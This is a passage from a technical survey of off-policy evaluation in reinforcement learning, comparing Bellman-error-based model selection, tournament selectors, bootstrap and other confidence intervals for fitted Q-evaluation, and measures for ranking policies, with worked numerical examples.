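In the Bellman error, value errors with the same sign at consecutive steps mostly cancel. At $\gamma=0.99$, a Q-function that is 50 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.5. One that is wrong by +1 or −1 at random has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, which is twice as large, although its values are 50 times as accurate. An average absolute Bellman error of 1 under the target policy is compatible with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

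Their other objection is that when data are missing, as in the clinic without treated unstable patients, a wrong Q-function can have zero Bellman error on all the records.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested both points on five deterministic simulated robots, where the double-sampling problem does not arise. They compared FQE with Bellman residual minimisation, which trains directly on the Bellman error. On all 25 off-policy datasets, FQE had the smaller value error and the larger Bellman error. With the noisiest data on the Humanoid robot, residual minimisation had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63% of the average true value. FQE had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%.

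Zitovsky and colleagues reply that the Bellman error can work under three conditions: the analyst estimates it accurately, the data cover the relevant states and actions, and at least one candidate has a low Bellman error. They illustrated the last condition with a four-state problem. When all the candidates had high Bellman errors, the one with the lowest error led to a policy with a return of 0.185, while another would have given 0.953. Once the set included candidates with low Bellman errors, the top choices were all close to optimal.

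The reply explains some of the earlier failures, but better estimation could not have changed the robot results, because Fujimoto and colleagues already had the exact Bellman error. Coverage is a more plausible explanation for the off-policy results, but an analyst usually cannot verify coverage. Zitovsky and colleagues' guarantee is also loose. With 10,000 equally common state-action pairs and $\gamma=0.99$, it allows a value error 10,000 times as large as the Bellman error.

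Fujimoto and colleagues found that, with on-policy data, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among functions trained by the same algorithm. Bellman error may therefore be more useful for comparing several FQE runs than for comparing FQE with a method that directly minimizes Bellman error.

### Estimating the Bellman error by regression

Supervised Bellman Validation, proposed by Zitovsky and colleagues, avoids double sampling by fitting one extra regression per candidate. They use 80% of the episodes to regress the candidate's targets on the state and action, which estimates its Bellman update. The score is the mean squared difference between the candidate and this regression on the remaining 20%. In the example, the regression averages the targets at s to 0.5 for each of the first two candidates. The true values then score 0 and the wrong ones 0.03125, so the score correctly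 favors the true values.

The regression must itself be tuned, and *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that choosing the regression's function class is another unsolved model-selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues answer that each candidate's regression targets stay fixed, so ordinary validation loss can tune the regression.

That answer works only if one of the available regressions is accurate enough. Suppose they all give the same prediction for states A and B. The estimated update is then 0.5 for both, the true values score 0.125, and the wrong ones score 0.03125, so the analyst would again choose the wrong ones. Validation loss identifies the best of the regressions, but a loss that looks low does not establish that the regression's error is small compared with the differences between the candidate value estimates.

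Zitovsky and colleagues tested their method on Q-functions for policy learning, whose targets use the best next action. On four Atari games, they chose among up to 100 networks per dataset. The five policies the method selected had average returns 65% to 95% of the way from the worst possible choice to the best, depending on the game. Selecting by squared TD error gave 47% to 87%. The scoring took almost a week per dataset on six A100 graphics processors. When the only candidates were shallow networks, all with high Bellman errors, the method picked much worse policies than the best available.

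### Tournaments between candidates

A batch value-function tournament (BVFT) uses the candidates themselves in place of a separately chosen regression class. The analyst compares two candidates at a time, grouping state-action pairs so that each candidate's value is constant within a group. Averaging a candidate's targets within each group gives an estimate of its Bellman update, and the candidate's score against that opponent is its root-mean-square distance from the estimate. Its final score is the largest of these distances over all opponents.

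This builds on Geoffrey Gordon's 1995 result that averaging within groups cannot undo the shrinking done by the Bellman update. If one of the two candidates is the true Q-function, it is constant within every group, and with full coverage only the true function scores zero. It scores zero against every wrong candidate, so comparisons between two wrong candidates do not prevent its selection.

But a neural network rarely gives two records exactly the same value, so each group usually contains one record. The group's average is then that record's own target, and the score becomes the squared TD error again. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore round the values before grouping. Coarser rounding removes more of the variance from the score but adds approximation error, so they try several levels and keep the one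 that gives the lowest score.

They also used a version of the method for fixed policies to choose FQE's settings on three simulated robots. Choosing settings separately for each policy gave more accurate value estimates than using the best single setting for all policies. The theory is less encouraging, because halving the target error takes 16 times as much data. When no candidate is exact, the bound also multiplies the best candidate's largest error by $(2+4\sqrt C)/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ measures coverage. With $C=4$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 1,000.

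### LSTD-Tournament

Liu and colleagues replaced the grouping with least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), the method that solves FQE's linear system directly. They treat two candidates as the features of a linear model, $\phi=(Q_i,Q_j)$. If $Q_i$ is the true Q-function, the parameters $\theta=(1,0)$ reproduce it exactly, so they must solve the LSTD equations $A\theta=b$, where

$$A=\mathbb E_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\,\big(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',\pi)\big)^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb E_\mu[\phi(s,a)\,r].$$

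Substituting $\theta=(1,0)$ gives the amount by which $Q_i$ violates these equations:

$$A\theta-b=\mathbb E_\mu\left[\begin{pmatrix}Q_i(s,a)\\ Q_j(s,a)\end{pmatrix}\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\right].$$

Taking the largest absolute entry, and then the worst case over all $m$ candidates, gives the score:

$$\mathcal L(Q_i)=\max_{k\le m}\Big|\mathbb E_\mu\big[Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|.$$

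The TD error is never squared, so its randomness averages out. In the example, take the true values and the wrong values (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) as the two candidates. The TD errors of the true values average zero in every state, so their score is 0. Those of the wrong values average 0 in s, −0.25 in A and +0.25 in B. Multiplying by the true values gives

$$\tfrac14\cdot1\cdot(-0.25)+\tfrac14\cdot0\cdot0.25=-0.0625,$$

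and multiplying by the wrong values themselves gives −0.03125. The score is the larger absolute value, 0.0625, so the analyst picks the true values.

The guarantee assumes that the true Q-function $Q_{i^*}$ is among the candidates and that the held-out records are independent of those used for fitting. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected candidate's error in the policy value is at most

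$$\max_{i\ne i^*}\frac{24\,V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix $A$ for a wrong candidate paired with the true one. Halving the bound takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times for BVFT.

The constants can still be enormous. In the example, $\sigma_{\min}$ is about 0.0099, so with $V_{\max}=1$ an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would require about 3.4 billion records. If the wrong values were (0.5, 0.99, 0.01), the two features would be nearly identical and the matrix $A$ nearly singular. The bound would then be about 780 times larger, even though choosing those values would do almost no harm. An analyst comparing similar FQE settings can easily end up with candidates this close together.

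### The Hopper experiments

Liu and colleagues needed candidates whose quality they could control, and unstable FQE runs did not provide them. They instead altered the physics of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to make one grid of 15 simulators with different gravity and another of 15 with different amounts of noise. In each experiment, one simulator stood in for the real world and was used to generate a log of 3,200 transitions. Every simulator in the grid was also used to compute a candidate Q-function, by averaging 128 simulated runs from each relevant state and action. The selectors then had to pick the best candidate for each target policy.

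LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable. Some selectors beat it in particular environments but did very badly when the true environment changed. One of them scored each simulator by the distance between the next state it generated and the recorded one, and performed poorly when noise was high. This score gives a noise-free simulator an advantage over the correct one. If the real next state has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance is $\sigma^2$ for a simulator that always predicts the mean, but $2\sigma^2$ for the correct simulator, because its own noise adds to the real noise. BVFT mostly gave the same results as squared TD error, possibly because 3,200 records were too few to form useful groups.

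Liu and colleagues also tested regression-based selectors on smaller sets of five simulators. These selectors used the simulators to construct possible Bellman updates. The researchers expected this extra information to help, but LSTD-Tournament generally did better than these selectors.

They then varied how much the simulators differed. Selection was hardest when the differences were moderate, because very similar simulators gave nearly the same policy value and very different ones were easy to tell apart. To test misspecification, they removed the true simulator and moved the remaining candidates further from it. All the methods got worse at a similar rate. To test coverage, they mixed data from the target policy with data from a very different policy. Most methods got worse as the target policy's share fell towards zero.

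### When no candidate is exact

An analyst's FQE runs will all be somewhat wrong, so a guarantee that assumes one exact candidate has limited use. Van der Laan and colleagues address this with pairwise Bellman validation, which multiplies the TD error by differences between candidates. With $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$, the score is

$$\max_j\Big\{\big|\mathbb E_\mu[h_{ij}\,\delta_{Q_i}]\big|-\tfrac14\big|\mathbb E_\mu[h_{ij}(s,a)\,(h_{ij}(s,a)-\gamma h_{ij}(s',\pi))]\big|\Big\}.$$

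If $Q_j$ is close to the truth, $h_{ij}$ is close to the error of $Q_i$, so the first term responds directly to that error. The second term penalizes bad opponents $Q_j$. A very wrong $Q_j$ makes the first term large even for a good candidate $Q_i$, but that term grows in proportion to $h_{ij}$, while the penalty grows with its square. In the example, the true values score 0 and the wrong ones score 0.023.

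The guarantee bounds the selected candidate's error by a multiple of the best candidate's error, plus a term that shrinks with more data, but it holds only if the data meet a certain condition. In the earlier two-state example with estimates $\theta$ and $2\theta$, the condition fails when a third of the records come from state 1. Every candidate in that class then scores zero in both this tournament and LSTD-Tournament. Selecting by squared TD error would give the right answer in this example because the transitions are deterministic.

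Weighting the records by the target policy's occupancy removes the condition but requires estimating density ratios. Van der Laan and colleagues choose among ratio estimates with a similar tournament, then moderate the weights by raising them to the power 1/5.

They compared the selectors on the Hopper benchmark of Liu and colleagues and on 220 settings from DeepOPE, a benchmark with four simulated robots. In each DeepOPE setting, the candidates were 60 actual FQE networks. The table gives mean absolute errors in the policy value, in units of return for Hopper and as fractions of the range between the best and worst reference policies for DeepOPE.

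| Selector | Hopper, main grids | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise validation, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Every tournament beat squared TD error. But on DeepOPE the tournaments performed almost the same, and even the best had an average error of 59% of the full range. A selector can only choose among the estimates it is given, so these errors may come from the candidate estimates as much as from the selection. Weighting helped in further tests where about a tenth of the logged episodes followed the target policy.

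### Scoring each round of FQE

The methods so far judge a finished Q-function. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, instead judges every regression that produced it. For each round, the analyst computes the held-out loss of one setting and subtracts the lowest loss that any setting achieves on the same targets. Miyaguchi calls this difference the Bellman regret. The total for setting $X$ over $H$ rounds is

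$$\frac1C\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-h}\sqrt{\mathrm{Regret}_h(X)},\qquad C=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}.$$

Because the targets are the same, their randomness cancels. In the example, let one setting be a table and the other a single constant for all states. In the table's second round, the targets for s are random, so the table has a loss of 0.125. Its regret is zero because the constant has a higher loss, 0.25, on those targets. In the constant's first round, the constant has a loss of 0.1875 and the table has a loss of zero, so the constant's regret is 0.1875. The analyst correctly picks the table.

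This works without any further settings to tune, but it takes many regressions. Ten settings and 100 rounds need 10,000, since every setting has to fit every other setting's targets. The bound on the final error is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$C\,D\,\Big(\min_X\varepsilon(X)+C\,n^{-1/4}\Big),$$

where $D$ is the root-mean-square density ratio at the worst step. The term $\varepsilon(X)$ is the error of setting $X$ in reproducing the Bellman update of the least favourable function. A small $\varepsilon(X)$ is therefore close to Bellman completeness, a stronger requirement than having one good final estimate. With ten undiscounted steps, $D=2$ and 10,000 records, the second part alone contributes 20, although returns can only range from 0 to 10.

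### Cross-validation for single decisions

For single decisions, the analyst can compare policy values directly, without a Bellman equation. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, split the log at random, then compute each candidate estimate on one part and an unbiased estimate, either importance-weighted or doubly robust, on the other. They average the squared difference between the two over ten splits and choose the estimator for which this average plus one standard error is lowest.

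The unbiased estimate is noisy, but for a given split its noise adds the same expected amount to every candidate's score, whereas the noise term in the squared TD error changes with the candidate. To limit the noise, Cief and colleagues give more data to whichever of the two estimates has the higher variance.

The tests used nine classification datasets, converted so that the log records only whether the chosen label was right. When choosing among importance weighting, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, the selection method avoided the worst option and did better on average than two earlier selection methods. It also tuned the settings of seven other estimators, often about as well as formulas designed for each one. A biased validator tended to favour estimators with a similar bias, which is a reason not to use one FQE run to validate another.

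Cief and colleagues leave the extension to repeated decisions as future work. The validator's variance makes this extension difficult. In the earlier one-state problem with ten decisions, trajectory weighting estimated the value as zero on 38% of the logs. If all the candidate estimates are positive, cross-validation on such a log would choose the lowest one, whatever the true value.

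## What do confidence intervals around an estimate cover?

Suppose an analyst runs FQE on the two-state clinic's log, which has 100 records of treated unstable patients, and reports a policy value of 1 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.07. The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If the clinic collected many logs of this size and the analyst computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true policy value. Statisticians call this percentage "coverage", but we call it the hit rate to distinguish it from the coverage of the data.

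The width of a reported interval can reflect any of four quantities:

- Sampling uncertainty is how much the estimate would change with another log of the same size. In the clinic it comes from chance in the number of recoveries, and gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.033. With 10,000 records it would be 0.0033.
- Seed variation is how much the estimate would change if the analyst trained again on the same log with a new random seed. A table has none, but a neural network does.
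- Bias from the function class or from poor coverage is the error that remains however many records and seeds the analyst uses.
- The spread of individual returns is how much patients differ under the same policy. In the clinic, the central 95% of returns runs from 0.06 to 2, and more records never narrow it.

An interval that covers one source of error can be narrow while the error from another source is large. For example, Deng and colleagues' robot-arm runs differed little between seeds on one set of tasks, but all had errors of about the same size.

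| Interval | What its width reflects | What must hold for it to contain the policy value |
|---|---|---|
| Refits on the same log with new seeds | Seed variation | The log and the function class cause no error |
| Bootstrap over episodes | Sampling uncertainty, plus seed variation if the seeds change too | Adequate function class and coverage |
| Normal approximation | Sampling uncertainty | The same, and a large log |
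| Concentration bound on reweighted returns | Sampling uncertainty in the worst case | Known action probabilities and bounded weights |
| Minimax value interval | Bias from the function class | One class contains the true Q-function or density ratio |
| Conformal interval or return distribution | Spread of individual returns | No general condition, because it describes single returns |

### Bootstrapping FQE

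The statistical bootstrap simulates collecting a new log by resampling the old one. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applies it to FQE as follows.

1. Run FQE on the full log of $K$ episodes to get the estimate $\hat v$.
2. Draw $K$ episodes from the log at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run FQE on the resampled log and record the new estimate minus $\hat v$.
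4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 100.
5. For a 90% interval, find the 5% and 95% quantiles of the differences and report $[\hat v-q_{0.95},\ \hat v-q_{0.05}]$.

Suppose the estimate is 10 and the two quantiles are −1 and 3. Subtracting the quantiles from the estimate gives an interval of 7 to 11, whereas adding them would give 9 to 13. The refits tended to exceed the estimate from the original log, so that estimate probably exceeds the true value too. The subtraction corrects for small-sample bias, which FQE has even when it stores values in a table. For example, if the clinic had treated only 10 unstable patients, the estimate would average 0.99 over many logs instead of 1.

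If the model is a neural network, using a new seed for every refit includes seed variation in the interval. But the fit in step 1 also has a seed error, which the subtraction doubles. If the seed makes that fit 0.1 too high, the whole interval moves up by 0.2. Averaging the estimates from several seeds in step 1 reduces this error.

A hundred refits take a lot of compute, so Hao and colleagues also tested a version that needs less. It picks a subset of about $\sqrt K$ episodes, resamples $K$ episodes from that subset, and compares the estimates from the two sets. With 10,000 episodes, each refit uses only 100 distinct ones.

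In 2021, Hao and colleagues tested 90% bootstrap intervals for tabular FQE on Cliff Walking, a small grid world. The share of intervals that contained the true value approached 90% as the log grew, and the intervals were almost as narrow as those computed from the true error distribution. They were much narrower than intervals from concentration inequalities, which allow for the worst case, even when the target policy had collected the data. With only 10 episodes, the bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often, so Hao and colleagues recommend the method for logs of more than 50 episodes.

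The bootstrap also gave good results with a linear model of 400 features on Mountain Car, where a car must climb a hill. For a neural network on a sepsis simulator, the evidence is a set of plots showing confidence regions for logs of 100, 300 and 500 episodes. These plots are weaker evidence than a measurement, over many logs, of how often the region contains the true value.

The sepsis regions covered two policies at once. Refitting both policies on the same resampled logs shows how strongly their errors are correlated. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45.

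### Whole episodes or single transitions

An analyst could instead resample single transitions, as Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) did in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*. This treats transitions from the same patient as independent. Suppose 100 patients each have 50 daily records, and an unrecorded difference in severity shifts all of a patient's rewards by the same amount. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 1 between patients, the average reward has a standard error of 0.1. Resampling the 5,000 days separately would give 0.014, so the interval would be about seven times too narrow.

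If the recorded state contains everything relevant, the TD errors of the true Q-function are uncorrelated from one step to the next, and resampling episodes should agree with resampling transitions on a large log. The two can still differ on small logs. Hao and colleagues found that on Cliff Walking, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of FQE's errors, while resampling transitions produced a highly irregular distribution.

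*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this depends on the size of the log. It compares both methods with a third, which estimates the transition probabilities by counting and simulates new logs from them. The third method also works when the analyst has only fragments of episodes. The table gives hit rates and average widths of 95% intervals on a version of Cliff Walking where each step has a reward of −1, a fall has a reward of −50, and the data came from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

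| Episodes | Resampled episodes | Resampled transitions | Simulated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, width 944 | 99%, width 2,370 | 72%, width 687 |
| 100 | 99%, width 67 | 100%, width 264 | 86%, width 96 |
| 200 | 94%, width 5.6 | 90%, width 5.5 | 88%, width 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, width 2.5 | 95%, width 2.5 | 94%, width 2.5 |

Each hit rate comes from 100 logs, so differences of two or three points mean little. With 500 or more episodes, the choice of method made almost no difference. With 50 episodes, no method gave a useful interval, although resampling episodes had a hit rate of 93%. When the target policy had collected the data, 50 episodes were enough to give an interval with a width of about 10.

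The extreme widths probably occur because resampling can drop the only recorded way out of a state. Any given record has a 37% chance of being absent from a resampled log. Without that exit, the fitted process can stay in the state and collect penalties for a very long time. Resampling whole episodes makes this less likely because every recorded state then has a recorded route to the end of its episode, although the target policy may not take that route.

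### What the guarantees require

Kostrikov and Nachum proved that, as the dataset grows, bootstrap intervals for the direct method contain the true value at the intended rate, provided that every state-action pair the target policy visits has a frequency in the data above some fixed positive number. Problems with continuous states or actions almost never meet this condition.

The bootstrap needs an estimate that changes smoothly with the data, and a bounded density ratio does not guarantee this. With infinitely many state-action pairs, some can be extremely rare under both the policy and the data, so their ratio is moderate but a tiny change in the log removes them. The estimate for such a pair then jumps from its recorded outcome to the model's default value.

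Their first correction smooths this jump by mixing each pair's records with a fixed prior. For rewards, with $\hat d$ for frequencies in the log,

$$\hat R_\kappa(r\mid s,a)=\frac{\hat d(s,a,r)+\kappa\,R_{\text{prior}}(r\mid s,a)}{\hat d(s,a)+\kappa}.$$

Suppose $\kappa=0.01$, the recorded rewards for a state-action pair average 1, and the prior's average is 0. The smoothed average is 0.91 if the pair makes up 10% of the log, 0.5 if it makes up 1%, and 0 if it never appears. With this smoothing, the bootstrap is valid without any coverage condition, but the interval is for the smoothed value, which can differ from the true one. For neural networks, weight decay was used to similar effect.

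The second correction is for small logs, where resampling underestimates the variance. With a single record, every resampled log is identical and the interval has zero width. Kostrikov and Nachum add two copies of each record, one with a higher reward and one with a lower, and resample from the enlarged log. They shift the rewards by a quarter of their standard deviation, which raises the reward variance by only 4%. At $\gamma=0.999$, a shift large enough to guarantee the hit rate would be more than 1,200 times the largest possible reward.

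In Kostrikov and Nachum's 2020 tests on Frozen Lake, another grid world, the plain bootstrap's intervals contained the true value far too rarely when there were fewer than 50 episodes. Adding noise to the rewards brought the rate close to the intended level, usually slightly above it. They then tested neural networks on three simulated robots, with five repetitions. FQE without weight decay sometimes gave intervals entirely outside the plotted range. A fitted model of the environment needed such strong regularisation that some of its intervals for HalfCheetah, a running robot, missed the true value. Training several models on the full log without resampling also gave poor intervals.

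Large-sample theory offers a way to avoid refitting. With a table and a fixed number of steps, Wang, Li and colleagues show that FQE's error is approximately normal with variance $\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ episodes, where

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h}\mathbb E_\mu\Big[w_h(s_h,a_h)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_h+V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big)\Big].$$

Here $w_h$ is the density ratio at step $h$ and $V^\pi_{h+1}$ is the value of the next state. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. In the earlier one-state example with ten decisions, $w_h$ is 2 on half of the records and 0 on the rest, and the reward variance is 1. Each step contributes 2 to $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2=20$, and with 1,000 episodes the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14, as before.

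Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, extend this to smooth nonlinear models with parameters $\theta$:

$$\sigma^2=\frac1H\sum_{h,h'}\nu_h^\top\,\Sigma_h^{-1}\,\Omega_{h,h'}\,\Sigma_{h'}^{-1}\,\nu_{h'}.$$

The gradient of the Q-function with respect to $\theta$ plays the role that features play in a linear model. The vector $\nu_h$ is the average gradient under the target policy at step $h$. The matrix $\Sigma_h$ is the average outer product of the gradient with itself over the logged data, and $\Omega_{h,h'}$ is the average of products of gradients multiplied by the TD errors. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a version of the episode bootstrap reproduces this distribution.

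Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires Bellman completeness, exact regressions, three continuous derivatives and a unique correct set of parameters. ReLU units lack these derivatives at zero. Most networks also have many equivalent sets of parameters, because swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged. For ordinary networks, the theory is therefore closer to a guide than a guarantee. If completeness fails, their interval doesn't include the approximation error, which they leave to separate results.

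For doubly robust estimates, Shi (2025) explains in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual standard error is valid if the errors in the Q-function and the density ratio both shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$ for $N$ records. The remaining bias is roughly the product of those errors, so it shrinks faster than the sampling error, which shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 records, $N^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Shi also notes that nearly all interval methods assume the target policy was fixed in advance, which isn't true if the analyst learned it from the same log.

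### A narrow interval around the wrong value

This invented example uses the earlier case of two states with true values 9 and 10, where a model that could only represent constants estimated the policy value as 5 instead of 9. The log contains 10,000 patients with one transition each, half from each state.

Each resampled log has a slightly different share $p$ of records from state 1, with a standard deviation of 0.005. FQE converges to $10(1-p)$, so the refits have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the 95% interval runs from 4.90 to 5.10. It misses the true value by almost 4. With a million patients, the interval would narrow to 4.99 to 5.01. Refitting with new seeds would not help, because every refit uses the same unsuitable model.

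Missing data can have the same effect. In Amortila and colleagues' example, the FQE estimate never changes from its starting value, so the interval has zero width if every refit starts from the same value.

In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) bootstrap a fitted Q-function on four problems and report 95% intervals, each for the value from one starting state.

| Problem | True value | Bootstrap interval |
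|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −413 | −1,566 to −1,046 |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.40 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 1,990 | 1,820 to 1,880 |
| Potassium treatment, hospital records | 1 | −1.28 to 0.92 |

The paper counts three misses, but according to its printed figures, the fourth interval also misses. The sepsis interval misses by about 20 times its width, which is hard to explain by sampling error alone. With only one interval per problem, the results can't be used to estimate a coverage rate or to separate bias from other faults in the fit.

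### Intervals that need no correct value model

With known action probabilities, each episode's importance-weighted return is an independent, unbiased estimate of the policy value. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes how Philip Thomas and colleagues used this in 2015 to derive a lower bound on the policy value from concentration inequalities. The simplest such inequality is Hoeffding's. If weighted returns lie between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

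$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_iG_i-b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This holds at any sample size, but $b$ can be very large. Suppose rewards in the ten-decision example lie between 0 and 1. Returns can then reach 10 and weights 1,024, so $b$ is 10,240. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the analyst must subtract 396 from an estimate of a value that cannot exceed 10. Reducing the margin to 1 would take 157 million episodes. Inequalities that use the observed variance can give smaller margins. Kostrikov and Nachum point out that such inequalities typically need unbiased estimates, so an analyst cannot simply apply them to FQE.

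Mandyam and colleagues average returns simulated with a fitted model of the environment, then correct that average using importance-weighted returns from real episodes. Over 25 or 50 repetitions per problem, their 95% intervals covered the true value 96% to 98% of the time. The coverage guarantee holds for large logs even if the model is wrong, but it relies on accurate action probabilities for the behaviour policy. In the inventory problem, that policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When the researchers shifted ten of these probabilities by 0.02, coverage fell from 96% to 82%.

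Minimax value intervals measure the bias that the bootstrap misses. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Jiang and Huang (2020) with showing how to construct them so that they are valid for finite samples. The idea follows from the doubly robust expression for a Q-function $f$ and a weight function $w$:

$$L(w,f)=\mathbb E\big[f(s_0,\pi)\big]+\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,\big(r+\gamma f(s',\pi)-f(s,a)\big)\big].$$

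If $f$ is the true Q-function, $L(w,f)$ equals the policy value for every $w$. So if a class $\mathcal F$ contains the true Q-function, the policy value must lie between the smallest and largest $L(w,f)$ over that class. The analyst can compute these bounds for every $w$ in a second class and keep the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. Swapping the roles of the two classes gives another interval, which is valid if the second class contains the true density ratio instead.

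In the invented example with true values 9 and 10, setting every weight to 1 gives $L=5+4\,(f_2-f_1)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the values of the two states. If the analyst assumes only that state 2 is worth between 0 and 2 more than state 1, the interval is 5 to 13, which contains the true policy value of 9. Adding the true density ratios of 0.2 and 1.8 to the weight class shrinks the interval to the single point 9. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the Q-function is constant, the interval is the single point 5. With a finite log, the ends of the interval also need a margin for sampling error.

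### The range of individual returns

Conformal prediction produces an interval for a new outcome. The analyst fits a predictor on one part of the data, measures its errors on another part, and adds a suitable range of those errors to each new prediction. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, a 95% interval contains its outcome with at least 95% probability, even if the predictor is poor. Changing the policy changes the distribution, so the analyst then has to weight the held-out errors by how likely they are under the target policy.

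Mandyam and colleagues use this for patients who start in the same state. They compare each recorded return with simulated returns from the same starting state, compute a weighted range for the differences, and add that range to the average simulated return. Their theorem guarantees that the range contains the difference between a real and a simulated return with nearly the intended probability. They use the result as an interval for the average return, and in their tests it contained that average 92% to 98% of the time. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it applies only to single differences.

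A range for individual outcomes can exclude their average. Suppose a policy has a return of 0 for 99% of patients and 1,000 for the other 1%. The average return is 10, but the central 95% of returns are all 0.

Distributional evaluation estimates the whole distribution of returns. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends FQE to do this. For each record, the training target is the current estimate of the return distribution at the next state, with each return multiplied by $\gamma$ and the reward added. The fit then minimises a measure of distance between the predicted and target distributions.

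Many familiar distances between distributions fail. Total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently, is at its maximum between a guaranteed return of 0 and a guaranteed return of 1. Discounting the second return to 0.9 doesn't reduce it, so the errors need not shrink from round to round. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, does shrink. But suppose a state leads with equal probability to a guaranteed return of 0 or a guaranteed return of 1. Every distribution between 0 and 1 has an average Wasserstein distance of 0.5 from these two targets, so minimising that average doesn't single out the correct even split. Hong and colleagues show that functional Bregman divergences avoid this problem because the average of the targets minimises them, just as the mean minimises squared error in ordinary FQE.

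The resulting distribution shows how returns vary across patients, which the policy value alone does not. In the clinic, the policy value is 1, but about 5% of patients have a return below 0.1 because they stay unstable for so long. With unlimited data, a confidence interval for the policy value would shrink to 1, while the return distribution would still include those patients. The fitted distribution has its own sampling error and bias, so the analyst would need a separate interval for its mean.

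## Is it easier to rank policies than to estimate their values?

An analyst choosing among ten treatment policies needs to know which is best, but does not need the exact value of each. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), a paper on validating robot policies, notes that choosing a model often does not require exact values, and that recent work therefore studies ranking directly. Ranking is easier than estimating values when the estimates share the same error, but it can be just as hard when their errors differ.

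Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 9 and 7. If FQE overestimates each by 50, the estimates are 60, 59 and 57, and the ranking is correct. If the overestimate instead grows with the policy's distance from the data, and is 0, 3 and 6, the estimates are 10, 12 and 13. The ranking is then reversed, even though the largest error is 6 instead of 50.

For two policies A and B with biases $b_A$ and $b_B$, where A is truly better, the ranking is correct if

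$$J(A)-J(B)>b_B-b_A .$$

So the size of each bias doesn't matter, only the difference between them compared with the true gap.

### Rank correlation, regret and absolute error

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the policies' estimated ranks and their true ranks. For $N$ policies without ties, it equals

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for a correct ranking and −1 for a reversed one, and random rankings average 0.

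Regret@k measures how much an analyst loses by trying only the $k$ policies with the highest estimates:

$$\text{Regret@}k=\max_{i}J(\pi_i)-\max_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}J(\pi_i).$$

Absolute error is the distance between an estimate and the true value. All three measures require the true values, so researchers usually compute them in simulators. The table shows four sets of estimates for five policies with true values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

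| Estimates, in the same order | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 | Regret@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 58, 56, 54, 52 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 11, 6, 4, 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 11 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same rank correlation, but an analyst who deploys the top-ranked policy gets the best policy in the third row and the worst in the fourth. The first row leads to the right choice even though its error is far larger than the fourth row's.

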